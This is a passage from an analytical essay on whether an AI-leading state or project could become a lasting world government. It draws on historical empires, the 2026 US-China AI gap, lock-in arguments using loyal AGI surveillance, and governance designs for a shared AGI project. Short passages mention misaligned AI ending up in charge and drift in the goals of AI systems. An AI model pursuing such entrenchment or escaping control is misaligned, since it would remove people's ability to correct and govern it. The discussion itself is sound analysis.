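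In practice, a follower would also need something it could withhold from the leader. American chip restrictions work because the United States and its allies control important parts of the supply chain. China's closest equivalent is its control of rare earths, whose export it restricted in 2025.

### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Some of Davidson's critics think diffusion would be far too slow to save the followers. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because hardly any people would know the secrets if AI systems did the research.

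Davidson replied that AI would also speed up copying, and that anyone copying a technology starts with useful clues. He also thinks that selling and publishing spread more technology than spying does. They disagreed partly because the critics pictured the followers as engineers without comparable AI, while Davidson assumed that other countries would have their own AI or could buy access to the leader's.

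He accepts that a six-month lag could be too long while AI is rapidly improving itself. But he expects those improvements to run out, after which other countries would soon have AI about as good. If robots and factories still needed many years to multiply, the followers could catch up. His critics expect the leader to own more than half of the world's most useful industry by then. A six-month lead could be enough if robots could build more robots fast enough to double their number every month or two, but it probably wouldn't be if doubling took a year or more.

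Kokotajlo (2019) made an early version of the critics' case in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but later found a mistake in it. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress speeds up and the rivals discover 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas keep the leader ahead for less than four months.

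A leader that made all its own discoveries and kept them secret could maintain its lead, measured in time, because its stock of secrets would grow as fast as everyone's progress. But if 90% of its new ideas came from public research, its lead would shrink dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is less likely the more progress is spread among many groups. He still thought one company with 30% of the strategically important research would probably be enough for such an advantage.

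### The American lead in late 2026

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI vary considerably. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself said the model was three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

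Other comparisons make the two countries look almost equal. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the difference at around 3% in October. A few percent on a test can represent several months of progress, so these figures may be compatible with the others.

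The gap has probably widened since. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 in the latest ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scores 47. In October the firm had introduced a harder test, with more software engineering and scientific research, which put the Chinese models at a disadvantage. But the gap then grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

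These figures are evidence about the size of the head start in RAND's model and about whether λx is positive. Even if the lag stayed at seven months, rivals could still be falling further behind, because seven months brings more improvement when progress is faster. There are also signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. That makes a positive λx more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit stays with the leader.

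Several American projects share the country's lead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62 on the same test, just behind Claude. This suggests that, for now, no single project is far ahead of everyone, which is MacAskill and Hadshar's condition. It also supports Davidson's expectation that American companies would compete to sell their technology abroad. However, all these comparisons cover released models, so they would miss a company's lead in unreleased ones.

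Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may give countries that trail the leader good AI of their own. In early 2026 the best of these models were an average of four months behind the closed models, according to Epoch AI, so a country without an AI industry can get fairly recent AI if it has the chips to run it. The lag may be greater in the capabilities that matter most to a military rival. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July, performed significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

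American companies are also trying to prevent distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that this crackdown and export controls could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The result will help show how much diffusion depends on the leader's cooperation. A sharp slowdown in Chinese progress would mean that copying was important and that the leader can restrict it. Otherwise, Chinese companies' own research must have contributed more to their progress.

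Export controls affect the hardware gap and are evidence of whether a leader would give up sales to stay ahead. Washington has been willing to consider selling China the H200 chip, which suggests that its effort falls well short of the one Davidson has in mind. China's own chip programme would narrow the hardware gap if it succeeded.

For now that gap looks large. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. The largest head start in Sytsma's simulations was about sevenfold. But Huxiu's figure is for two companies, and DeepSeek has only part of China's computing power, so the gap between the countries could be much smaller.

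Davidson's threshold of half of world output is further away, since the United States would have to roughly double its share to reach it alone. The United States and its allies together are already past the threshold, but the allies would have to agree to stop trading with much of the world, and the Dutch and Taiwanese companies that American chips depend on could demand a large part of the gains.

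## What happened when one empire had no equal

No government has ever ruled the whole world, so the nearest evidence comes from empires that dominated the region they knew. The historian Walter Scheidel writes in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Rome at its height ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, and that no European power since has ruled more than about 20%. A single government ruled all of China for 1,008 of the first 1,800 years AD, according to *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2014).

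These empires are poor stand-ins for a world government, because both had dangerous neighbours. Persia captured the Roman emperor Valerian in AD 260, and horsemen from the steppe, the grassland to the north, attacked China for some two thousand years. Both governments were also weak by modern standards. Around AD 100 Rome had about 360,000 soldiers for 60 million people, and orders could take weeks to reach the frontier. The two empires can show how rulers behaved with no equal nearby, but not how they would behave with no outsiders at all. Most of the argument also rests on a single comparison, between Europe and China, which differed in many other ways.

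### Why division may have helped Europe

The idea that Europe gained from its divisions is old. David Hume wrote in 1742 that small neighbouring states were good for learning because they limited both power and authority. The economic historian Eric Jones revived the idea in *The European Miracle* (1981). He argued that governments competed for taxpayers and skilled people, which limited how badly they could treat them.

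Scheidel goes further and argues that Rome's most important contribution to the modern world was that its empire fell and was never restored. He examines seven later chances to build a similar empire, from the eastern Roman reconquests of the sixth century to Napoleon, and concludes that none came close. A single empire would have brought more peace. But emperors who wanted to preserve the existing order tended to stifle experiment and dissent, he says in Stanford News' *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says* (2019).

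In a divided Europe, anyone who needed a ruler's money could ask more than one ruler. After the king of Portugal turned him down, Christopher Columbus eventually got his ships from Spain. The Ming emperors of China sent enormous fleets as far as Africa between 1405 and 1433. When opinion at court changed, the voyages stopped, and China had no second court to continue them. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021) quotes Scheidel's description of this as "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making".

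Dissenters could find protection as well as money abroad. In 1723 the king of Prussia gave the philosopher Christian Wolff 48 hours to leave the country or hang. Wolff found a post in Marburg, in another German state, and Prussia's next king invited him back in 1740. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) describes ten such careers. He thinks Europe's rulers failed to suppress new ideas because doing so would have required them all to agree on what to ban. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo, a publisher in the Dutch city of Leiden printed his next major book.

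A Roman had nowhere comparable to go. When Augustus banished the poet Ovid in AD 8, he sent him to a town on the Black Sea that Rome also controlled. (Even in Europe, refuge had its limits. French officials could not reach the sceptic Pierre Bayle in Rotterdam, and his brother died in a French jail, reputedly because of that.)

Mokyr also collected data on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. Those born between 1500 and 1550 moved 4.8 times on average, while those born a century later moved 3.4 times. The decline fits his view that rulers gradually stopped persecuting people who could leave. But many scholars moved to study or find work, and Mokyr could not separate these moves from flight. He also had no comparable data for China.

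Military competition helped ordinary subjects less. Koyama notes that European kings were weak after Rome fell and had to bargain with their nobles, and that this bargaining later gave rise to parliaments. But in much of western Europe, the cost of war eventually helped monarchs take control of taxation and spending.

Jones and Mokyr disagree about whether competition kept taxes down. Competition did lower some tolls, because traders could choose between routes, according to a Cato Institute review of Scheidel's book. Mokyr argues that Britain was one of Europe's most successful economies and one of its most heavily taxed, and that its wars were largely why taxes were so high. He thinks what mattered was that nobody could enforce a single orthodoxy across the continent, which would mean that rivalry between states did much more to protect heretics than to limit taxes.

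### How the direction of threats shapes empires

Ko and colleagues have an explanation for why China kept reuniting and Europe did not. Their model treats a region as a line, like Koyama's later one of Japan and China, but here two governments that share the region also arm against each other. It uses these symbols:

- Λ is the strength of the threat at the frontier, and α is how quickly it fades inland.
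- M is the strength of an army at its capital. At a distance t from the capital, it falls to M − βt².
- θM² is what the army costs.
- δ is the share of the region that must be safe if the people are not to revolt.

If only one frontier is dangerous, an emperor puts his capital close to it and needs an army of

M = Λ − α(1 − δ).

If both frontiers are equally dangerous, he has to defend them from the middle and needs

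M = Λ − α(1 − δ)/2 + βδ²/4.

The last term is the extra strength he needs to reach both frontiers from one base. The table applies the model to a region of length 1 that yields 100 in tax. The other values, α = 40, β = 50, δ = 0.9 and θ = 5/32, are invented for illustration.

| Threat from outside | Military spending by one empire | Military spending by two states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 each |
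| 6 at both ends | 31 | 10 each |
| 24 at one end | 62.5 | The exposed state needs 62.5 but collects only 50, so it collapses |

The bottom row resembles China, where only a large state could afford to hold off invaders from the steppe. The middle row resembles early medieval Europe, which faced Vikings, Magyars and Arabs on different sides. In that row the two states need no extra troops, because the armies they keep against each other are already strong enough to stop the invaders. With no outside threat, the two states still spend a fifth of their revenue arming against each other, while the emperor disarms completely.

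In the model, unity also lowers taxes, because an emperor can sometimes keep his people content more cheaply by cutting taxes than by defending more land. The population therefore grows faster in peacetime. But the emperor protects no more of the country than he must, so a successful invasion does more damage.

The tax records fit this well. In 1750 European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person, compared with 11.8 grams in China. These amounts were about 27% of the cost of bare subsistence in Europe and 6% in China.

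China's population was also less stable than Europe's. It fell by about 30 million, nearly a third, between 1223 and 1292, as the Mongols conquered the country. The Black Death caused the only comparable collapse across Europe after the fall of Rome. These figures are rough, because collapsing governments stop counting people. Official records show China's population falling from over 50 million to 7 million in the third century, but a modern estimate puts the low point at 23 million.

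Ko and colleagues tested whether the steppe helped to unite China by comparing the number of nomadic attacks in each decade with whether China was united, over about two thousand years. There were 2.5 attacks per decade on average, and in the long run each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance of unity. Within the same decade, however, an attack slightly lowered the chance of unity, presumably because invasions broke up states before new ones formed.

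The location of China's capitals is also consistent with this. Chang'an and Beijing, both close to the northern frontier and far from the main population centres, served as the capital for 84% of the years in which China was united.

Ko and colleagues could not repeat the statistical test for Europe because counts of European states exist only at hundred-year intervals. Their model also cannot explain why the number of states kept rising after 1100, when the outside threats had receded. They suggest that early division had by then allowed independent cities and the papacy to become strong enough to resist any new emperor.

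In 1755 the Qing dynasty conquered the Zunghars, the last great nomadic empire in Asia. Qing military spending then fell in real terms until the 1850s, much as the model predicts for an empire without enemies. But the Qing still had enemies, and Britain attacked by sea in 1839.

### Song China and other difficult cases

Song China is an obvious objection to the idea that unified empires stagnate. Between 960 and 1127 its population grew by an estimated 0.87% a year and its capital, Kaifeng, reached a million inhabitants, according to a passage quoted in Esoteric Revue's *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2026). Song craftsmen invented movable type, and Song armies used gunpowder.

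However, the Song had an equal. From 1005 they paid the Khitan empire to their north silver and silk every year to keep the peace, and in 1127 another northern people, the Jurchen, captured Kaifeng. Koyama cites the historian Tonio Andrade, who points out that China was often divided and at war until 1683. The Song can therefore count as evidence for either side.

China's later record makes a single empire look worse for invention. Hardly any of the inventions in Joseph Needham's history of Chinese science date from after 1400, Mokyr says in Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026). But he and his co-authors now attribute much of the difference between Europe and China to how people cooperated. Europeans joined guilds, universities and self-governing cities with people they weren't related to, while the Chinese relied more on extended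 clans. If that was the main cause, a united Europe with the same universities might have kept inventing. Mokyr also refuses to call the Chinese path a failure, since the empire's main aims were stability and internal peace, and it largely achieved them.

Outside danger was not enough to drive progress in China, which faced two thousand years of steppe attacks without becoming exceptionally innovative. The nomads may have been the wrong kind of rival. They had no cities for a Chinese army to capture and few industries to copy, and a scholar with a banned book was unlikely to find a printer among them. Emperors had to fear conquest by the nomads, but they did not have to fear that their subjects would envy life on the steppe or leave for it in large numbers.

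Political division did not produce an industrial revolution in India, the Middle East or Africa. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr accepts that it was not enough by itself. Europe's scholars also shared Latin and a common culture, some of it inherited from Rome, and they wrote to each other often. An author could therefore be safe in one small state and still have readers in all the others. Koyama adds that size mattered, because the rich city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy were too small to pay for their own defence in the long run.

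Each of these conditions is plausible, but together they make the argument harder to test, because medium-sized rival states with a common language of learning existed in Europe and perhaps nowhere else. Koyama finds the case for fragmentation fairly persuasive but says nobody yet knows how much it mattered, partly because scholars have studied India and the Middle East much less closely.

Even if division did make Europe inventive, it also caused terrible suffering. The Thirty Years War of 1618–48 killed people on the scale of China's worst wars. The educational reformer Jan Comenius, one of Mokyr's ten examples, found refuge in several countries but lost his family and his books. Competition also sent European states overseas to conquer other peoples, who bore much of the harm. China's wars were less frequent, but five of them before 1750 killed more than five million people each, compared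 with two in Europe.

### How dominant empires ended

All the empires in history that did not turn into nation states eventually broke up, Scheidel writes. Outside invaders, revolts and fragmentation usually worked together:

| Empire | Outside invaders | Revolt | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin China, to 206 BC | The steppe tied down a large army | Conscripts and old noble families rose from 209 BC | The winners briefly divided the country |
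| Han China, to AD 220 | A minor part at the end | The Yellow Turban rising of 184 | Generals split the country into three states |
| Western Rome, to 476 | Goths, Vandals and Huns | Generals fought repeated civil wars | Provinces became separate kingdoms |
| Mongol-ruled China, to 1368 | Almost none | The Red Turban risings from 1351 | Rebel leaders held separate regions until one of them won |
| Ming China, to 1644 | The Manchus conquered the country | A rebel army took Beijing first | Ming loyalists held parts of the south for years |

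Ko and colleagues count three of the ten dynasties that ruled a united China as having fallen to nomadic invaders. But two of the three, the Ming and the Jin, were already failing when the invaders conquered them. The last Ming emperor hanged himself when Chinese rebels entered Beijing, some weeks before the Manchus arrived, and a civil war between princes had severely weakened the Jin.

Foreign danger also caused revolts. It forced emperors to keep large armies on the frontier, and a frontier general could turn his army against the emperor. An Lushan, who commanded troops in the north-east, did this in 755 and captured both capitals of the Tang dynasty. The war killed millions of people, and the dynasty never fully recovered.

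Conquest also changed China less than one might expect. Mokyr notes that invaders from the steppe often began to speak and dress like the Chinese, and that they accepted most Chinese institutions. The new ruling family governed through much the same bureaucracy as the old one.

If nothing lay outside the empire, there would be no invasions, no frontier armies and no foreign wars to pay for. In the model, an emperor without foreign enemies never falls, because his people revolt only if he fails to protect them from outsiders. Real people also revolt for other reasons. According to the traditional account, the Qin conscripts rebelled because they faced execution for arriving late. The Red Turbans rebelled after floods, famine and forced labour.

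Mongol-ruled China is the most useful of these cases because the dynasty lost the country to its own subjects, who had hardly any foreign help. When the rebels approached Beijing in 1368, the emperor fled to the steppe. Rulers of the whole world would have nowhere to flee, so they might fight much harder to keep power.

Empires could also fragment without outsiders, but this depended heavily on distance. Ko and colleagues found that empires with two equally strong military centres either behaved like separate states or broke apart. They expect β, the rate at which an army weakens with distance, to be much lower today than before modern transport. A Roman governor who rebelled might have had months to prepare before the emperor's army arrived, but a modern government can send aircraft the same day.

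If a world government broke up, its pieces would be foreign countries to one another, and outside pressure would return. How long that would last is hard to predict, since China usually reunited and western Europe never did. Without invaders, either outcome is possible in the model, because one empire can cover its costs and so can two rival states.

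## What a world government would remove, and what it would leave

Immanuel Kant expected a government of the whole world to break up. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 work, he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He thought a single power over all nations would be a "soulless despotism" that first stifled whatever was good in its subjects and then collapsed into anarchy. He preferred a peace federation of many independent states, although he regarded the ordinary relation between states as one of war. He admitted that a despot can also bring peace, but only by making everyone weak.

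Two centuries later the philosopher John Rawls agreed. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he wrote that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil wars.

Kant thought a global tyranny would collapse because a government's control weakens with distance. He was writing in 1795, when a letter from London took months to reach India. A modern government can send an order around the world in less than a second and troops within a day or two. Whether a global tyranny fell would therefore depend much more on what its subjects could do without outside help.

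### Why a global tyranny might last

Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and the example of the West helped bring down Communism in eastern Europe. Ilya Somin points out in an essay for the Cato Institute that a totalitarian world government would face neither danger, and that its victims could not emigrate. It would also be the only government with nuclear weapons, so nobody could deter it from destroying a rebellious city as a warning to others.

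Bryan Caplan's dilemma would disappear too, because there would be no freer country for officials to visit and no rival to fall behind. Writing in 2008, Caplan thought new technology could solve a totalitarian regime's remaining problems. Medicine could keep its leaders alive longer, personality tests could screen their successors for loyalty, and better surveillance could expose plots, none of which requires AGI.

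Somin doubts that a world government would start out totalitarian, but a democratic one might not stay democratic. He supposes that it has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year and says this adds up to 37% over a century. The correct figure is 63%, and 37% is the chance that it would still be a democracy. Even a yearly risk of 0.1% would come to about 10% over a century. These yearly risks are only illustrations. Unlike a democracy that collapses today, a world democracy would have no democratic neighbours.

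*AGI and Lock-in* takes up the story after one institution has won. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that it has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a while, and wants to keep it. In *AGI and Lock-in* they argue that it probably could:

- It would store copies of its AI systems and everything else it needed in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster could destroy it.
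- It would prepare for natural disasters. The worst of them would block out the sun with dust for a few years, so it would need some energy that didn't depend on sunlight.
- It would build loyal AGI systems until they far outnumbered people and any AI systems that were not loyal.
- These systems would watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its reach.

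Such an institution might last for millions of years, and possibly trillions. The main things that could end it would be an encounter with a more powerful alien civilisation and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would want to do it. A large majority of the world's powers could set up the institution by agreement, so conquest would not be necessary.

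A world government would still have to keep its own goals from changing. Computers can preserve a file without errors almost indefinitely, but the goals of an AI system that keeps learning might change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting many systems with slightly different experiences vote on important decisions. Voting would cancel out random changes, but it would not help if one persuasive argument changed all the systems in the same way. A cautious institution might therefore forbid some kinds of philosophy, or even stop technological progress altogether. That would be very risky for a country with rivals, but a world government could do it, at least until the sun began to make the Earth uninhabitable.

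The case for a permanent global regime therefore combines two different assumptions:

| What would keep the regime in power | Does it need AGI? | Does it need the absence of rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can invade | No | Yes |
| Subjects have no freer country to copy or flee to | No | Yes |
| Rulers can ban new technology without falling behind | No | Yes |
| The government can watch everyone | Less capable AI may be enough | No |
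| Leaders neither die nor soften | Perhaps not, if medicine and loyalty tests work well enough | No, but foreign examples make softening more likely |
| Soldiers and police never change sides | Probably | No |
| The regime's goals stay the same for millions of years | Yes, or something close to it | No |

A world government without AGI would still have ageing rulers and generals who might turn on them. AGI could make a regime safe at home, but the regime could still lose a war if it did not dominate the world.

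The rows that need AGI apply only if people have also solved the alignment problem. If people built AGI without solving it, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would end up in charge, which would not liberate anyone.

A regime might not need fear to stay in power. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks parents or governments could probably choose human children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of him and would never rebel.

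### How ten secure years could become a million

A world government could reach what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each secure period to secure a longer one. Whether this could continue indefinitely depends on what happens to the risk at each step. In the table, the first period lasts ten years and every later one is twice as long as the one before:

| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 10 periods (about 10,000 years) | Chance of lasting 17 periods (about 1.3 million years) |
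|---|---|---|
| 10% in every period | 35% | 17% |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much each time | 81% | 81% |
| The same, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of foreign conquest each year | 29% | Practically zero |

A regime that keeps halving its risk has about four chances in five of lasting forever. Even a very small risk that it can't reduce is enough to ruin those odds, because the periods keep getting longer. Rulers can try to make their police more loyal, but they have much less control over what a foreign power might invent. A world government would have no foreign rivals, so it could reach escape velocity much more easily.

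The leaders of a world government could end up ruling forever without planning to. MacAskill suggests that people who had secured power for a short time would want to keep it a little longer, since power helps with almost any goal. Giving it up might even seem irresponsible if fascists could take over later. New dangers such as home-made biological weapons would give the leaders a respectable reason to build surveillance systems, which they could then use against opponents.

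The regime could also extend its control gradually, first securing only its own position and later locking in particular laws. The same process could preserve something good. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States might turn out to have reached escape velocity for some of their liberal values, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into AI-enforced institutions.

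History is a reason for doubt. Many rulers have been secure for ten years and wanted to rule for much longer, and all of them eventually died or lost power. Each step needs a new source of security, such as a cure for ageing or soldiers who can't disobey. If those technologies prove impossible, the sequence stops after a few steps.

### How likely people think it is

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. When he quoted the estimate on Econlib in 2008, he said he had never lost sleep over it.

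Most of the 5% comes from the possibility that independent countries will disappear. Caplan would lower his estimate to 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall during the next thousand years, and raise it to 25% if the number fell to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5% would imply about a 20% chance of ending up with one country (0.2 × 25% is 5%, and the other case adds almost nothing). He would also raise the estimate to 10% if governments controlled cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality.

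These numbers are informed guesses, as Caplan says. They are useful mainly for showing how much he thinks the existence of other countries lowers the risk. On his figures, moving from today's number of countries to one makes a lasting global tyranny 250 times as likely.

Somin guesses that even if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two would be far below 50%. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has put the risk of lasting totalitarianism far lower than Caplan does.

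Such estimates can differ enormously depending on how people combine the steps. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of three events: a world government arises, it becomes totalitarian, and it then lasts a thousand years. Multiplying them gives 0.1%. But the same technology could cause all three. If there were a 10% chance of AI so powerful that each event became 50% likely, the combined risk would be about 1.3%, even if the average chance of each event were still 10%. Caplan made his estimate long before today's AI systems existed, so it may well be too low for the same reason.

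### The case for a global authority

Some people would take this risk because the alternative also looks dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If people had been able to make them at home from ordinary materials, cities probably could not have survived.

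Very few people would have to misuse such a technology to cause a disaster. If one person in 100 million were willing to, that would be about 80 people worldwide. Bostrom argues that a civilisation in this position would need policing good enough to stop nearly all of them in advance, and global governance strong enough to make every country take part. Somebody could build the weapon in a country that refused. He recognises that the same powers would make a global tyranny easier to create and harder to remove.

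The other danger comes from states themselves. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba, which was not vital to the basic security of either. Deterrence would have to keep working for as long as separate states had nuclear weapons, whereas a world government could take those weapons away.

Somin replies that a few major powers can usually solve global problems by agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 greatly reduced the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer, without a world government. The argument is good when a handful of countries cause most of the harm, as with greenhouse gases, but much less convincing for a weapon that a small group could build anywhere.

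Caplan's estimate of the chance of a lasting tyranny is about 25 percentage points higher with a single country than with an unchanged number of countries. As a rough comparison, suppose such a tyranny would be exactly as bad as the end of civilisation, and a world government would remove every other threat to civilisation. A world government would then be worthwhile only if those threats had at least a 25% chance of ending civilisation over a thousand years, or about 1 in 3,500 each year. The yearly chance of a large nuclear war may well be higher than that, but such a war might not end civilisation for good. A world government would also leave some dangers in place, such as misaligned AI, and this raises the threshold. The threshold would be lower if tyranny is less bad than extinction because people might eventually escape it.

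Creating a world government could itself cause a disaster. Bertrand Russell once argued that nuclear weapons made a world government so urgent that the West should go to war with the Soviet Union to get one. Caplan similarly worries that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could persuade people to accept a world government that then proved catastrophic.

### Whether a world state could stay free

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that a world state will come whether or not anyone plans it, probably within one or two hundred years. He defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his account, fear makes countries compete for better weapons, and war becomes so destructive that small states can no longer protect anyone. He doesn't think fear is enough to produce a world state, because nuclear powers that deter one another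 might prefer a stand-off to giving up their independence.

He therefore adds a second force, the desire of people and groups to be recognised as equals. As long as a country can decide by itself to attack outsiders, the outsiders' equality depends on that country's goodwill. Weaker countries will keep demanding equal status they can enforce, and more of them will have weapons that can hurt stronger ones. Wendt expects states to stop fighting one another first, then to promise mutual defence, and finally to make that promise binding.

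The world state he describes could be loose. It would not need a single army or a president, and national forces could carry out its decisions, much as the forces of NATO members carry out NATO's. A completed European Union that covered the whole planet would qualify.

Wendt also answers Kant, arguing that a world empire that treated some of its people as inferior would be unstable because they would keep struggling for recognition. Even if Germany and its allies had conquered the world, he argues, the conquered peoples would either have broken the empire apart or won recognition within it. He adds that the present system is despotic in one respect, since a great power can kill civilians abroad without answering to them.

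Wendt's prediction of a world state has several weaknesses. Part of the evidence for it is an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent communities in 1000 BC and has about 200 now. But conquest produced many of the mergers behind that decline, and the number of states has grown since 1945 as empires broke up. Wendt counts that growth in his favour too, because peoples must win recognition before they can unite as equals. If both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that a world state can't be a certainty because very little except death lies beyond human choice.

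AI creates a more serious problem for Wendt's answer to Kant. Wendt argues that conquered peoples get what they want because they can revolt, or because their rulers eventually need them to accept the state as legitimate. Subjects facing an automated army might have neither source of power. If subjects were designed to be content, they might never want change, so in either case an unequal empire could be stable.

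The political scientist Daniel Deudney wants a world order that could not become an empire. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that people are insecure both when nobody can restrain their neighbours and when nobody can restrain their rulers. The founders of the United States tried to avoid both dangers by joining states in a union whose parts could check one another. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons now make such restraint necessary for the whole planet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has since rejected a top-down world state as impractical and prefers agreements under which states restrain one another.

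In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig compares this with the view that only an authoritative world state can prevent nuclear war. Governments such as China's and Russia's might refuse to join a liberal order modelled on the American republic because they would see it as American rule under another name. If they stayed out and kept their weapons, the danger of nuclear war would remain.

Deudney also argues that a world government would have no foreign enemies. Rulers have often used foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, but *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* concludes that a world government could not plausibly do so. Such a government would also need fewer soldiers.

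But rulers can find enemies at home. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and MacAskill puts the number killed at about 200,000. A world government could point to separatists or terrorists as enemies. If people had created it to stop home-made weapons of mass destruction, it would have a permanent and partly genuine reason to watch everybody.

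A federal constitution could limit the central government's powers, but Somin notes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in emergencies. Yunker (2015), in *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, is more hopeful that a federal world government could greatly reduce the danger of tyranny. His version would let member nations keep their own armed forces, including nuclear weapons, and leave the federation if they chose. That would preserve most of the outside pressure on the centre, but also most of the danger of nuclear war.

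### Sharing control of an AGI project

MacAskill and Hadshar argue in their Forethought note that if the first project to build AGI might become a world government by accident, people should design it with that possibility in mind. They tentatively recommend several features, but stress that other considerations could outweigh them.

They want a group of democratic governments to run the project, because the others could oppose any member that became authoritarian. They prefer democracies to a body representing the whole world, partly because 64% of people surveyed across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

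How much protection this gives depends on the voting rule. Suppose five governments run the project, with equal votes, and each has a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship during some period. If a majority decides, dictators take control only if at least three of the governments become dictatorships, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. If every government has a veto, all five would have to become dictatorships, and the chance is 1 in 100,000. But there is a 41% chance that at least one member becomes a dictatorship, and it could use its veto to block everything the others wanted to do, including reform of the project itself.

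These chances apply only if each government fails independently of the others. A war or an economic collapse could bring down several at once, and leaders of different countries could collude against their own voters.

MacAskill and Hadshar would also make the arrangement temporary, with members agreeing to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, when they knew more and had AI to advise them. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began under a temporary agreement in 1964. The United States held about 61% of it at first, and the permanent agreement of 1971 limited any member to 40% of the votes. So a dominant country will sometimes accept a smaller share, but Intelsat ran communications satellites, and losing control of it could not have cost any country its independence.

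A time limit also needs a rule for what happens if the talks fail. If the old arrangement continues, any member that benefits from it and has a veto can make it permanent. If the project has to shut down or give every member a copy of its AI, they all have a reason to negotiate, but one reckless government could force a break-up.

Each country would have a fixed number of votes, and the number would differ between countries. With one vote per country, about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain control by rapidly creating digital citizens, or by growing children in artificial wombs and having robots raise them. Fixed numbers of votes would prevent this, but MacAskill and Hadshar admit that the allocation could become very unfair as populations changed.

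Countries outside the project would receive a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their independence. Otherwise they might try to steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. These guarantees also matter because independent outsiders could still provide an external check on the project.

Promises to outsiders would be hard to make credible, because a project that could disarm every other country without bloodshed could also break any promise it made to them. Outsiders would be much safer if they had defences that the project couldn't defeat, or an AI-enforced treaty of the kind MacAskill describes. In either case the project would no longer be a world government in Bostrom's sense, and it might be unable to stop an outsider from developing a catastrophic weapon.

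None of these rules would matter if the AI systems didn't follow them. A country with 10% of the votes and secret control of the military AI would have more power than all the others together.

### Whether internal checks could replace foreign ones

Kant thought that even "a race of devils" could govern itself if its members were intelligent. They would need a constitution that set their selfish aims against one another, so that none of them could exempt themselves from the law. A world government could try to do this by building substitutes for the pressures that foreign countries now exert:

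| Pressure from foreign states | Possible substitute inside a world government | How the centre could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Regions with their own armed forces | Disarm them, or control the AI systems they depend on |
| A threat that forces rulers to reform | Competitive elections, or a right to secede | Postpone the elections or forbid secession |
| Comparison with other countries | Regions with different laws, and a free press | Impose the same laws and censorship everywhere |
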